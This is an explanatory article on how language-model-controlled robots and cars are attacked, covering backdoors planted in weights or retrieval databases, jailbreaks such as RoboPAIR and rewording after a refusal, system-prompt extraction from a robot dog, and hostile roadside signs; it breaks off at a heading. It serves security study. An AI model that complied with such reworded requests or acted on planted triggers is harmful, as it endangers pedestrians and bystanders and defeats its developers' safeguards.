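# Backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injection in robots and driving agents that use language models

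## How a language model controls a robot or car, and where an attacker can get in

An embodied language agent is a robot, drone or vehicle in which a language model makes some or all of the decisions. The model is often a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. Older machines followed rules that engineers wrote by hand, or learned a single task from data. According to *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), builders began using large language models for reasoning and planning in the 2020s, so that a person could give an instruction in ordinary words and the machine would work out the steps.

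That flexibility also helps people who want the machine to do harm, and their attacks fall into three classes. In a backdoor attack, someone plants a behaviour in the model before deployment, and it appears only when the model encounters a chosen word, object or situation, called the trigger. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model does what its developers trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, someone other than the user puts instructions where the model will read them.

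Suppose a car with a language model on board comes to a crossing with people on it and accelerates. Bystanders would see the same thing whether the carmaker had installed a model that somebody had poisoned, a passenger had talked the model into it, or a stranger at the kerb had used a printed sign to cause it.

Researchers have demonstrated a version of each attack. Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, trained language models to behave normally except in scenes the attacker chooses. One example they give is a planner that accelerates when a pedestrian is ahead. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024), in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, showed seven short traffic clips to Dolphins, an open-source driving model from NVIDIA, and asked it for dangerous plans, including one to hit people on a crosswalk. The success rate across the three machines in their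 study often reached 100%. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, put a sign in front of DriveLM, a driving agent that ran on GPT-4o, while pedestrians were crossing. The agent correctly chose to stop, but when the researchers changed the sign's colours and kept its wording, it chose to drive on. None of these tests involved driving a real car at people, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are a poor guide to current systems, though the routes into the machine are the same.

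### One control cycle

Wen, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *DiLu*, built a driving system whose parts are easy to tell apart, and ran it in Highway-env, a simulator of multi-lane traffic. With the pieces that a passenger car or a household robot would add, one cycle runs like this:

1. The user makes a request, such as a turn at the next junction. The operator has already written a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. DiLu's system prompt describes the driving task, the format of the input and the answer, and some constraints on the reasoning.
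2. Sensors record the surroundings, and software turns the recording into a description. DiLu's descriptor fills in standard sentences about the road, the car itself and the vehicles around it.
3. The system searches a retrieval database, a store of past cases or facts. DiLu converts the description into a vector (a list of numbers that places similar texts close together) and fetches the most similar past scenes, each with the reasoning that suited it.
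4. The planner, which is the language model, receives all of this as one input. DiLu's prompt makes it reason in sentences before it settles on a decision.
5. A translation step converts the decision into something the hardware accepts. Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, list function calls, Python scripts and basic motor commands as the usual forms.
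6. The motors, wheels or grippers carry out the command.
7. The sensors record the result, and the cycle begins again.

An attack has to work at every step from the model's input to the robot's movement. Robey and colleagues found that a method designed for chatbots often got the model to write calls to functions that the robot did not have, and these calls cannot make it move.

The fourth step matters most to an attacker, because the planner's input mixes text from the operator, the user, the surroundings and the database. Ma and colleagues trace both jailbreaks and prompt injection to the lack of strict isolation between the operator's rules and everything else. Vision-language models extend the problem to pictures. Burbano and colleagues write the working of such a model as

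$$y = f_l(f_v(I), f_t(p))$$

where the encoder $f_v$ converts the image $I$, and the tokenizer $f_t$ the text prompt $p$, into one shared numerical space. The language model $f_l$ then combines the two into the output $y$. Words on a poster and words from the operator therefore reach the model in the same form, and it has to infer from context which of them to obey.

DiLu's driving depended heavily on the entries it retrieved from its database. A complete run was 30 decision steps. With no entries, DiLu drove for a median of fewer than 5 steps before a collision, and with 40 entries in the database the median passed 25. After each drive, a language model reviewed the decisions, corrected the unsafe ones and stored the results, so the database accumulated text that no person had checked.

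In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested what an attacker could do with write access to such a store. They attacked a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a medical-records agent by adding malicious entries that made up less than 0.1% of each database. When a query contained the trigger, the system fetched a malicious entry 82% of the time, and the attack succeeded from end to end 63% of the time, so fetching a malicious entry did not always lead to the harmful outcome.

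### Planners that write and models that move

DiLu's planner writes its decision in words, and separate software acts on them. A vision-language-action model skips the written plan and maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements. In their survey of driving systems, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, give the general form

$$a_t = H(F(x \mid \theta))$$

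Here $x$ contains the images, the instruction and the vehicle's own state at time $t$, $F$ is a vision-language model with weights $\theta$, and $H$ is a final component that produces the action $a_t$. Weights are numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while the model runs. The action can be a list of points for the car to pass through, a curve of speed and steering over the next few seconds, or direct values for steering angle, throttle and brake. Some models in this family output words that other software parses, so the family overlaps with written planners.

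A large model that reasons at length is too slow to give a car the fresh commands it needs many times a second. This pushes designers towards a dual system, in which a slow model reasons and a fast one steers. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) describes an early example, DriveVLM, where a vision-language model reasons step by step while a second model refines the high-frequency control. General-purpose models still struggle with fast control. Walford (2026) reported in *GPT-6 is a Better Driver than Grok & Claude* that when three researchers had leading language models drive a Toyota Corolla round cones in a car park, the car moved in short lurches.

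Companies have adopted this split. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a vision-language-action model that Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes as the company's most capable. On two Mercedes-Benz production lines, in Hungary and Germany, the model moved the arms and hands of a humanoid robot that sorted metal brackets, while a separate reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the workflow. The company reports a 96% success rate but, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, did not disclose the length of the trial or the number of attempts. The same month, the Chinese carmaker XPENG (2026) announced a three-layer version for its cars and humanoid robots, in which a slow planner handles the task, a vision-language-action model reacts to the surroundings, and a third system coordinates the body and reports its state back.

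Each extra model is also another place to attack. In TrojanRobot, an attack described by Huang and colleagues, a poisoned vision-language model sits between the planner and the perception software, so the attack can work even if the planner has not been compromised. The poisoned model behaves normally until a particular object comes into view, and then it rewrites the user's instruction.

### Notation and working definitions

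One line of notation covers both designs:

$$a \sim p_\theta(a \mid s, u, o, k)$$

The machine draws its action $a$ from a model with weights $\theta$, given the system prompt $s$, the user's request $u$, the observation $o$ and the retrieved entries $k$. The symbol $\sim$ means "drawn from", so the same input can yield different actions on different runs. For a planner that writes text, $a$ is a plan that must still be translated into movement, while for a vision-language-action model it is the movement itself. If the system has no database, $k$ is empty. Otherwise, the system usually chooses which entries to retrieve based on $o$, so $k$ is not independent of $o$.

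Each class of attack changes a different term. A backdoor replaces $\theta$ with poisoned weights $\theta'$, a jailbreak replaces $u$ with $u'$, and prompt injection replaces $o$ with $o'$ or $k$ with $k'$. None of them needs to change $s$, though knowing its contents helps the attacker.

**Backdoor.** The attacker is someone who trains, fine-tunes or supplies the model, and acts before deployment. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular task.) Jiao and colleagues assume an attacker who fine-tunes a model for driving or household work, publishes it on a public platform and waits for users to adopt it because it performs well. The trigger then arrives through the ordinary inputs, in $u$, $o$ or $k$. If $x$ stands for all four inputs and $x \oplus t$ for the same inputs with the trigger added, their attacker wants three things at once:

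- $p_{\theta'}(a \mid x \oplus t)$ favours the harmful action.
- $p_{\theta'}(a \mid x)$ stays close to $p_\theta(a \mid x)$, so the poisoned model passes for a clean one.
- $p_\theta(a \mid x \oplus t)$ stays close to $p_\theta(a \mid x)$, so the trigger has no effect on a clean model.

The last condition separates a backdoor trigger from a hostile sign. The sign Burbano and colleagues used worked on a model that nobody had tampered with.

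**Jailbreak.** The attacker is the user, or someone who has taken the user's place, and acts while the machine is running. The attack gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse, so a robot that carries out a harmful order when plainly asked lacks a safeguard and has not been jailbroken.

**Prompt injection.** An attacker outside the conversation adds instructions to something the model will read. In the sign attack, the attacker only shows text within the camera's view and never touches the vehicle or its camera feed. An attacker who targets the database instead can plant instructions long before the drive on which the system retrieves them.

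These definitions leave some attacks out. A blurred camera image or a false lidar reading changes $o$, but it does not count here as prompt injection because it contains no instruction. Huang and colleagues also describe an attacker who intercepts the traffic between a robot and a model in the cloud and replaces the model's command with another. This changes $a$ after the model has finished, so a safer model would not prevent it. Researchers also define these terms differently. The clearest example is the database attack by Chen and colleagues, which they call a backdoor although it involves no retraining.

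### What the attacker knows

Security researchers describe an attacker's knowledge at three levels, and Robey and colleagues tested one machine at each.

With white-box access the attacker knows everything, including the weights and the functions that the robot accepts. Dolphins fits this level because anyone can download it. With grey-box access the attacker knows some of the parts. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the attacker knows which language model does the planning and which functions it can call, but not the motor controllers or the hardware safety filters. The grey-box test used a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot that combined a GPT-4o planner with conventional mapping and control software. With black-box access the attacker can only send inputs and watch what happens. The Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog that ran on GPT-3.5, accepted only voice queries.

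Huang and colleagues consider white-box attacks the most powerful but the least practical, because they usually require an insider or a complete leak. Black-box attacks are the most common, but they are weaker because they rely on trial and error.

The labels "black-box" and "white-box" are imprecise. Burbano and colleagues call their sign attack black-box, but their attacker knows the system prompt and can test signs on the model beforehand. Chen and colleagues assume full knowledge of the component that turns text into vectors, but show that the resulting triggers also work against components whose internals they could not see. A backdoor attacker almost by definition has white-box knowledge of the model, having trained it, but may know nothing about the car that runs it.

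What the attacker can write to is therefore a separate question. Jiao and colleagues compared three ways to set off a backdoor in a running system. Adding a trigger word to the planner's prompt required breaking into the machine's software. Arranging a scene required only an object at the roadside. Planting trigger words in the database required the ability to add entries and run searches, but no knowledge of how the search worked. The table lists the access needed for each of the three classes of attack, with prompt injection split by where the text goes.

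| Class | Attacker | Entry point | Moment of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Someone who trains, fine-tunes or supplies the model | Weights $\theta$ | Before deployment; the trigger follows while the machine runs |
| Jailbreak | The user, or someone in the user's place | Request $u$ | While the machine runs |
| Prompt injection in the scene | An outsider who can put text in the camera's view | Observation $o$ | While the machine runs |
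| Prompt injection in the database | Someone who can add or edit entries | Retrieved entries $k$ | Any time before the system retrieves the entry |

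## Backdoors: behaviour planted during training

The trigger for a backdoor can appear long after the training data is poisoned. An attacker who does not train the model can still slip poisoned examples into data that someone else will train on. The attacker may later put the trigger in place, but if the trigger is an ordinary scene, the machine can come across it by chance.

Jiao and colleagues worked through both stages for planners in a set of attacks called BALD. Their attacker exploits the fact that general-purpose language models of the time drove badly without fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 picked the right lane in 68.8% of Highway-env tests before fine-tuning and in 100% afterwards. On nuScenes, a dataset of recorded city driving that the researchers turned into written scene descriptions, its score rose from 48% to 72%. A developer therefore has good reason to download a driving model that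 someone else has fine-tuned.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 through the companies' own services, which let customers change a model's behaviour without seeing its weights. The third model they attacked, Meta's LLaMA2, is the only one with public weights, so it best fits the scenario in which someone downloads a free model that has been poisoned. All three models date from 2023 or earlier.

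### Three objectives

The attacker minimises three quantities, one for each of the conditions on a backdoor given earlier. Let $M_\theta$ be the clean model, $M_{\theta'}$ the poisoned one, and $t$ the trigger. Each model receives some worked examples $d$ and a description $q$ of the current scene.

1. The trigger works: $\min_{\theta',\,t}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(M_{\theta'}(d,q,t),\ r_{\text{attack}})\right]$
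2. Normal performance holds: $\min_{\theta',\,t}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(M_{\theta'}(d,q),\ M_{\theta}(d,q))\right]$
3. The trigger does nothing to a clean model: $\min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(M_{\theta}(d,q,t),\ M_{\theta}(d,q))\right]$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as two answers become less similar, $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over many scenes, and $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the harmful answer the attacker wants. The attacker can vary only the trigger in the third line, because the attacker doesn't control other people's clean models.

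Jailbreaks and hostile signs fail the third condition, as does the attack in *TRAP* (2026), which optimises a visual patch against a vision-language-action model without changing the model. That attacker does not need access to the training process, as a backdoor attacker would. One way to test for the condition is to give the same input to a clean copy of the model. If the clean copy takes the same harmful action, the input is the cause.

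*BadVLA* (2025), the first backdoor attack designed for vision-language-action models, used two everyday objects and a block of pixels as triggers. With a trigger in view, a clean copy of OpenVLA, an open model that controls a robot arm, lost at most 3.4 percentage points of task success, while a poisoned copy completed between 0% and 5% of its tasks.

The third condition fits a trigger phrase better than a trigger scene. If the trigger is an obstacle in the road, a clean driving model should also change its answer when the trigger appears, but unlike the poisoned model, it does not select acceleration.

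### A phrase as the trigger

Jiao and colleagues chose their trigger phrase by testing candidates in the prompt, which takes little compute, before fine-tuning. To check whether the phrase affected models without the backdoor, they added it to ordinary questions and tested versions fine-tuned on clean data. On Highway-env, accuracy changed by 1.6 points for GPT-3.5, by 0.8 for PaLM2 and not at all for LLaMA2. On nuScenes, it changed by 2, 8 and 4 points respectively, with LLaMA2 moving in the opposite direction to the other two. The nuScenes test had 50 scenes, so the 8-point change amounts to four answers.

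The poisoned training examples contained faked reasoning. On Highway-env the correct rule is to take the lane with the longest time to collision, but the examples taught the model that when the trigger phrase appears, the more dangerous lane is the safe one. For comparison, the researchers ran BadChain on fine-tuned models. BadChain is an earlier attack that puts malicious worked examples in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent, and its last two columns cover a version of BALD that uses a scene as the trigger.

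| Model | Test | BadChain | Trigger phrase | Trigger scene | False alarms, trigger scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Highway-env | 12.9 | 100 | 95.1 | 13.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | nuScenes | 22.0 | 100 | 78.0 | 12.0 |
| LLaMA2 | Highway-env | 48.4 | 100 | 74.2 | 22.6 |
| LLaMA2 | nuScenes | 26.0 | 100 | 86.0 | 16.0 |
| PaLM2 | Highway-env | 5.6 | 100 | 100 | 42.0 |
| PaLM2 | nuScenes | 10.0 | 100 | 36.0 | 2.0 |

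The BadChain paper had reported an average success rate above 85% on general reasoning problems, using models without this kind of fine-tuning. Jiao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for a specific task makes a model much harder to mislead through examples in its prompt. The comparison is uneven, though, because the BALD attacker trains the model while the BadChain attacker only writes to its input, so it measures how much an attacker gains from access to the weights.

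The phrase needed little poisoned data to work. With 7.5% of the fine-tuning examples poisoned, the attack success rate was nearly 100% on both GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2. The share of poisoned examples matters little to an attacker who owns the whole dataset, since nobody else will inspect it, but it matters more to one who can only contribute examples to someone else's data.

The figure does not hold for every kind of model. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) re-ran two attacks on SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, with each attack poisoning 2% of the data. SilentDrift never fired. TabVLA fired in 38% of tests on one task and 73% on another, but the model's accuracy on clean inputs dropped to 86% and 56%, respectively. They count both attacks as failures to plant a backdoor.

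### Ordinary scenes as triggers

Jiao and colleagues also trained models to respond to a situation, such as a common object in the road, so that the attacker would not need to break into the running software. They generated 42 variations of one scene in the driving simulator CARLA and had GPT-4 describe the images. A language model then rewrote the safe answers so that the reasoning led to acceleration, without any openly malicious language.

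Trained in the simplest way, GPT-3.5 accelerated in 94% of the intended scenes, but also in 96% of harmless scenes that resembled them. The researchers then added 21 of these similar scenes, which they call boundary scenes, to the training data with correct answers. This cut the false alarm rate to 10% but also lowered the success rate to 18%. When they also gave the harmful and harmless answers visibly different patterns of reasoning, the success rate rose to 78%, with 12% false alarms.

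A false alarm can expose the attacker and is also dangerous, because the car accelerates towards an obstacle when nobody is attacking it.

PaLM2 did not reliably distinguish trigger scenes from boundary scenes. On Highway-env it responded to every trigger scene but also to 42% of the boundary scenes, while on nuScenes it responded to only 36% of the trigger scenes and 2% of the boundary scenes. Jiao and colleagues write in their abstract that scene triggers achieve success rates "exceeding 65%" and up to 90%. PaLM2's 36% on nuScenes is far below that range, and two of the Highway-env results are above it. The average over the six tests is 78.2%.

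Scene triggers also reduced accuracy in normal driving more than phrase triggers did. On Highway-env, GPT-3.5 was 100% accurate after fine-tuning without a backdoor but 78% accurate with a scene backdoor, and PaLM2 fell from 99.2% to 80.6%. Both backdoored models were still more accurate than the same models before fine-tuning, which is the comparison the researchers stress. However, a developer who also had a version fine-tuned without a backdoor would notice the gap, so the second objective was not met on this test.

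These models read descriptions of a scene, so on a road the camera and perception software would first have to detect the object and include it in the description. Later attacks work on models that take in the picture itself. *BEAT* (2025) trained agents built on vision-language models to carry out a multi-step plan chosen by the attacker when a certain object came into view. The training data contained pairs of nearly identical episodes with and without the object, much like BALD's boundary scenes. The attack succeeded in up to 80% of cases with almost no false activations. For driving, *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used graffiti and a change of language in the text as triggers. The poisoned model scored slightly better than the clean one on BLEU-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, so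 a buyer checking for a drop in that score would not detect the backdoor.

### Where the planted behaviour can sit

BALD poisons the planner, which gives its reasoning and decision in a single answer. In many robots, the model also writes an instruction and then converts it into a command that the control software can parse. Xie and Wei-Kocsis studied whether a backdoor survives that conversion.

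*From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) assumes an attacker who publishes an adapter, a small file of extra weights that a developer loads on top of an unchanged base model. The test robot ran on ROS 2, widely used software for connecting a robot's parts, and took its commands in JSON, a structured text format, with named values for speed, turning and duration. The researchers built two poisoned adapters for each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. One corrupted the plain-language instruction, and the other corrupted the JSON command.

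The plain-language version changed the model's text but usually not the robot's action, because the model still produced the JSON command that matched the user's original request when the software asked for it. The JSON version made the robot turn left against the user's instruction in about 83% of triggered attempts, in simulation and on a small wheeled car. Without the trigger, the robot obeyed in more than 93% of cases, and it still responded in less than a second.

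The plain-language version probably failed because of how this system is designed. A robot that passed on the corrupted instruction without rechecking the user's words would presumably act on the error. Xie and Wei-Kocsis also used 300 poisoned examples alongside 500 clean ones, so 37.5% of the data was poisoned, five times the share that was enough for BALD's phrase.

An attacker can plant a backdoor with access to even less of the system. Robot makers often rent a large model on somebody else's server and train only a soft prompt, a short series of learned numbers that the robot sends ahead of each request to steer the model towards its own tasks. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025), an attack also known as Robo-Troj, poisons only the soft prompt, so inspecting the server's model would not reveal the backdoor. With 10% poisoned data, the attack's success rates were between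 97.3% and 100% across seven models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and two small versions of DeepSeek-R1. The models still answered at least 99.4% of ordinary requests without harm.

MuTRAP is distinctive in planting many triggers at once, so that an attacker need not use the same suspicious word every time. The extra triggers made false activations more common. With ten triggers picked by the methods of earlier attacks, random other words set off the backdoor up to 71.6% of the time. Selecting the triggers by optimisation reduced the rate to 2.5%. In a demonstration with no reported success rate, a poisoned planner also made a real robot arm go through the motions of cutting a toy hand with a toy knife.

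TrojanRobot inserts a poisoned model between the planner and the vision software and leaves all of the robot's own models clean. When the trigger object is in view, the inserted model reorders the planner's list of objects, so the arm handles the wrong one. Huang and colleagues class this as a supply-chain attack and treat poisoned training separately. The attacker doesn't need access to the robot's training data, but someone must build the extra component into the system, most likely a contractor the owner has hired to assemble the robot.

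In the first version of *TrojanRobot*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small vision-language model on 270 phone photographs, half of them with the trigger. Tested by itself, the model recognised the trigger every time. When it was installed with a real arm, the attack succeeded in 75% of attempts. There were five attempts at each of four tasks, and the success rates were 100% for two tasks, 60% for another and 40% for the last. Most of the drop in success came from differences between the robot's camera images and the phone photographs, and from errors added by the planner, the vision software and the arm's calibration.

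*Robot Collapse* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) is a later and larger version, with a different arm, 18 tasks, GPT-4-turbo as the planner and four different vision systems. The trained module was less successful here, working 17% of the time on average, though the arm completed only 59% of its tasks even without an attack. The module recognised the trigger in about 42% of pictures taken almost square on, and in none taken at more than 60 degrees. Success rates were higher, between 35% and 56% for three kinds of attack, when a large commercial model received hidden instructions in a system prompt. This is one of the attacks that fit two classes, because nobody had trained anything into the model's weights.

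### Models with no written plan

BALD's poisoned planners wrote out their bad reasoning and harmful steps, so anyone who read a plan before the machine acted could have stopped it. In one nuScenes example, the model wrote that the scene satisfied a traffic rule, which the attacker had invented, and justified speeding up as practice in managing speed. In a household simulator, a planner asked to wash the dishes wrote the correct steps, then added a section of extra steps to take a knife and put it on the bed.

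OpenVLA outputs only seven numbers at each step: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one to open or close it. A reader can use them to check whether a movement is safe, but they include no statement of purpose to compare with the user's request. Some vision-language-action models reason in words before they move, but *TRAP* shows that an attacker can target those words too, even without a backdoor.

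The lack of a plan also makes the attacker's job harder. A task can take hundreds of steps, and the effect of a trigger can fade along the way. When *BadVLA* tried ordinary poisoning, with triggered pictures paired with random movements, the resulting models could not complete a single task even without the trigger. The method that worked has two phases. The first changes only the part of the model that processes images, so as to minimise

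$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\lVert f_{\theta'}(x_i)-f_{\theta}(x_i)\rVert^2-\alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\lVert f_{\theta'}(x_i\oplus t)-f_{\theta'}(x_i)\rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the model's internal representation of an input $x_i$, $N$ is the number of inputs and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Minimising the first term keeps ordinary pictures where the clean model puts them. The subtracted term rewards moving triggered pictures as far away as possible. In the second phase the attacker freezes the image-processing part and trains the rest on clean data only. The rest of the model never learns what to do with a triggered picture, and when it meets one, the movements it produces are incoherent.

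The attacker therefore gets a malfunction and does not choose what the arm does. *BadVLA* measures success accordingly:

$$\text{ASR}=\min\left(1,\ \Big(1-\frac{S_t}{\hat S_t}\Big)\cdot\frac{S_c}{\hat S_c}\right)$$

$S_t$ and $S_c$ are the poisoned model's task success rates with and without the trigger, and the hatted symbols are the same rates for the clean model. In one test the poisoned model completed 95.0% of its tasks without the trigger and none with it, while the clean model completed 96.7% either way, which gives an attack success rate of 98.2%. The average attack success rates for the three triggers on OpenVLA were between 96% and 98%. These rates are not directly comparable with BALD's 100%, because the BALD planner had to reach one particular wrong decision, while the robot arm only had to fail. To an operator, occasional failures of the arm look like a mechanical fault.

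Later attacks give the attacker more control. According to the benchmark paper *AttackVLA* (2025), TabVLA makes the gripper let go whenever the trigger appears, while the paper's own attack, BackdoorVLA, aims to produce long sequences of actions that the attacker specifies. *TMT* (2026) shows the effects of three backdoors on the same simulated task, putting two groceries in a basket. With BadVLA, the robot moves away from the objects. With DropVLA, it approaches correctly, but then its gripper opens and interrupts the task. With GoBA, it competently picks up and carries a different object, which the attacker has placed in the scene. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes the same kind of harm on two real arms, a FANUC and an xArm 6, which learned from human demonstrations. The attack sends items to the wrong destination with physically normal movements,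 so a safety system has no jerk or collision to detect.

The trigger can also be something the camera does not capture. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses a small change in the robot's reading of its own joint positions, and the researchers tested it on five open models and five real-world tasks with 10% poisoned data. *Silent Sabotage* (2026) uses the robot's history of actions as the trigger in planners that ran on models such as Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, but the attacker plants the behaviour in the system instructions and does not change the weights.

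Syeda and Elmahallawy tested some of the earlier attacks on SmolVLA, using 100 recorded frames per test. *State Backdoor* succeeded in 86% of cases on a sorting task and 74% on a pick-and-place task. *BadVLA* succeeded in 38% and 82%, well below its near-perfect scores on OpenVLA. The two studies used different models, robots and measures, so the lower numbers do not refute the original ones, but they do show that a high success rate on one model is little evidence of how well an attack will work on another.

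Their own backdoor can be switched off. In its fullest form, it needs three triggers at once: a particular arm position, a faint pattern in the image and a code word in the instruction. A different code word keeps the robot behaving normally even when the other two triggers are present. The attack succeeded 71% and 63% of the time on the two tasks, and did not fire when the suppressing word was present. A simpler design using only arm position and image was less selective. On the pick-and-place task, it fired in 43% of cases with the full trigger and 46% with only part of it.

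Conditions of this kind make the behaviour harder to reproduce. If an arm with the three-part trigger injures someone, the operator might rebuild the scene exactly, with the same objects and starting position, but give the instruction in ordinary words. The arm would then most likely do the job correctly.

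## Jailbreaks: harmful actions obtained by request

A jailbreak works on the machine as its maker sold it, provided that the developers trained the model to refuse something and the attacker has a way to address it. Let $a^*$ be the harmful action, $u$ a plain request for it and $u'$ a reworded one. In the notation used so far, a jailbreak looks like this:

$$p_\theta(a^* \mid s,u,o,k) \approx 0 \quad\text{and}\quad p_\theta(a^* \mid s,u',o,k) \gg 0$$

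This pattern alone doesn't prove a jailbreak. The first probability can be close to zero because the robot misunderstood the plain request or could not plan the task. In that case, clearer wording corrects the failure without bypassing a safeguard.

A jailbreak requires the attacker to make a request to the machine, so many robots cannot be jailbroken, such as an arm that repeats a fixed programme. Dolphins and the Jackal accepted typed text, and the Go2 took spoken commands. Robey and colleagues point out that an attacker needs physical access to the Jackal or the Go2, which makes an attack considerably harder. A car's passenger already has physical access. A bystander who speaks to a voice-controlled robot is harder to classify.

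### Why chatbot jailbreaks fail on robots

Most chatbot jailbreaks written by 2024 worked badly on robots. *BadRobot* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested 100 of them on a robot planner that ran on GPT-4-turbo. Plain harmful requests produced the harmful action 25% of the time. Adding the jailbreaks lowered the rate to between 1% and 14%, depending on the type. These jailbreaks usually tell the model to take on a new character, which conflicts with the system prompt's instruction to act as a robot's assistant. The model might accept the malicious request but stop acting as a robot, so the robot would not move.

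Robey and colleagues had similar trouble with PAIR, an automated method in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies. PAIR often produced requests for information, such as a tutorial or a story, when the attacker wanted the robot to move. The code it did obtain often failed to account for obstacles in the room or called functions the robot lacked.

They adapted the method and named the result RoboPAIR. It belongs to the automated attacks that *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) contrasts with fixed lists of harmful instructions and hand-made templates. Each round goes as follows:

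1. An attacker model writes a request. Its own instructions include the robot's list of functions and examples of harmful actions.
2. The target, which is the robot's language model, answers.
3. A judge model scores the answer from one to ten for how far it complies with the harmful goal, and takes into account whether the answer contains code.
4. A syntax checker, also a language model, scores from one to ten whether the functions in the answer exist on this robot.
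5. If both scores reach a set threshold, the loop ends and returns the request. Otherwise the request, the answer and both scores go back to the attacker model for another try.

The researchers allowed ten rounds and set both thresholds at ten. GPT-4 filled every role except the target's. If no request reached the thresholds, they took the highest-scoring one. Two human experts checked the jailbreaks.

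RoboPAIR's requests are ordinary sentences, so a person can read them aloud to a robot that accepts only speech. Some other automated attacks add unpronounceable strings of characters.

The attack on the Go2 took an extra step. The researchers asked the robot repeatedly until it revealed its system prompt, which listed the functions it could call. They then ran RoboPAIR against OpenAI's service with the same system prompt and read the finished requests aloud into the robot's phone app. The attack therefore needed far fewer attempts on the robot itself, but it was only partly black-box because the researchers already had the system prompt.

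### Three machines, seven actions each

The researchers tested seven harmful actions on each machine, with five trials per action. They asked Dolphins for plans to cause collisions, drive off a bridge or run a red light. The Jackal and the Go2 shared a list that included blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden zone and secretly watching people.

| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
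| Plain request | 5/35 | 1/35 | 3/35 |
| Same request again after a refusal, with fewer details | 35/35 | 32/35 | 34/35 |
| Hand-made template | 33/35 | 30/35 | 31/35 |
| PAIR | 9/35 | 5/35 | 17/35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35/35 | 35/35 | 35/35 |

The columns measure different things, since Dolphins only had to write a dangerous plan for a short video clip, while the Go2 had to carry out the action. The rows are also uneven, because RoboPAIR could try up to ten requests per trial and the plain request was a single attempt. The extra attempts explain little of RoboPAIR's lead over the plain request, because two methods with no search came close to RoboPAIR's score.

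The researchers could not be certain which model the Go2 used. When asked, the robot answered that it used GPT-3.5, which was consistent with the feature's release date. They repeated the offline search with GPT-4 as the target, and RoboPAIR again succeeded in 35 of 35 trials, while PAIR's successes fell from 17 to 13.

A perfect score in 35 trials is still compatible with a true rate of a little over 90%.

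### Actions the model never refused

The only harmful action Dolphins agreed to when asked directly was accelerating through a stop sign. It complied in all five trials, but refused every direct request to run a red light. RoboPAIR's five successes on the stop sign are therefore not evidence that it can break a safeguard. Without them, RoboPAIR still succeeded in all 30 remaining trials on Dolphins. PAIR obtained the stop-sign plan in only two of five trials, fewer than direct requests did.

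The *BadRobot* benchmark has 277 harmful requests in seven categories. GPT-4-turbo carried out 79% of plain requests for sabotage, and the strongest attacks raised this to 97%. For pornography, the rate rose from 1% to 56%. An average over all the categories therefore combines cases where attacks overcame safeguards with cases where the model mostly complied without an attack.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the term more broadly. They score a response with two functions, $\mathbb{S}_{\mathcal{L}}$ for the words and $\mathbb{S}_{\mathcal{A}}$ for the actions, each equal to 1 if the output is safe and 0 if it is not. A malicious input counts as a jailbreak when

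$$\mathbb{S}_{\mathcal{L}} \cdot \mathbb{S}_{\mathcal{A}} = 0$$

Under this definition, a robot that obeys a plain order to do harm has been jailbroken. This works for a safety audit, where any harmful action counts as a failure. It works less well for an investigation, because adding a missing refusal is a different fix from making an existing one harder to bypass.

Robey and colleagues go further and call robots controlled by language models "fundamentally unaligned, even for non-adversarial inputs". (Alignment here means training a model to act in line with human values, including by refusing harmful requests.) Their main evidence, in the second row of the table, comes from trials in which they asked for something harmful, received a refusal, and then asked for the same movement without mentioning the harm. The earlier exchange remained in the model's input, so the model had the information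 to connect the two requests, but it complied in 101 of 105 trials.

The same three models refused between 86% and 97% of the plain requests, so "unaligned" overstates this. The results fit the narrower claim that refusals depended on whether the wording named the harm. The Go2 results also support this. All seven harmful actions can be built from the 24 functions in the robot's system prompt, and when the researchers read out the function calls inside a template, it complied in all 35 trials. One sequence of calls turned off its obstacle avoidance.

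Better training would not remove all of the difficulty, because the harm in a robot's action depends on both the action and the observation. A chatbot's developers can treat instructions for making a bomb as harmful wherever they appear. But an order to walk forward is harmful if someone is standing in front of the robot and harmless if the floor is clear, and an order to deliver a bomb is dangerous only if the robot is carrying one. Refusals based only on the request $u$ will therefore miss some dangerous orders and block some safe ones.

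### Refusing in words and acting anyway

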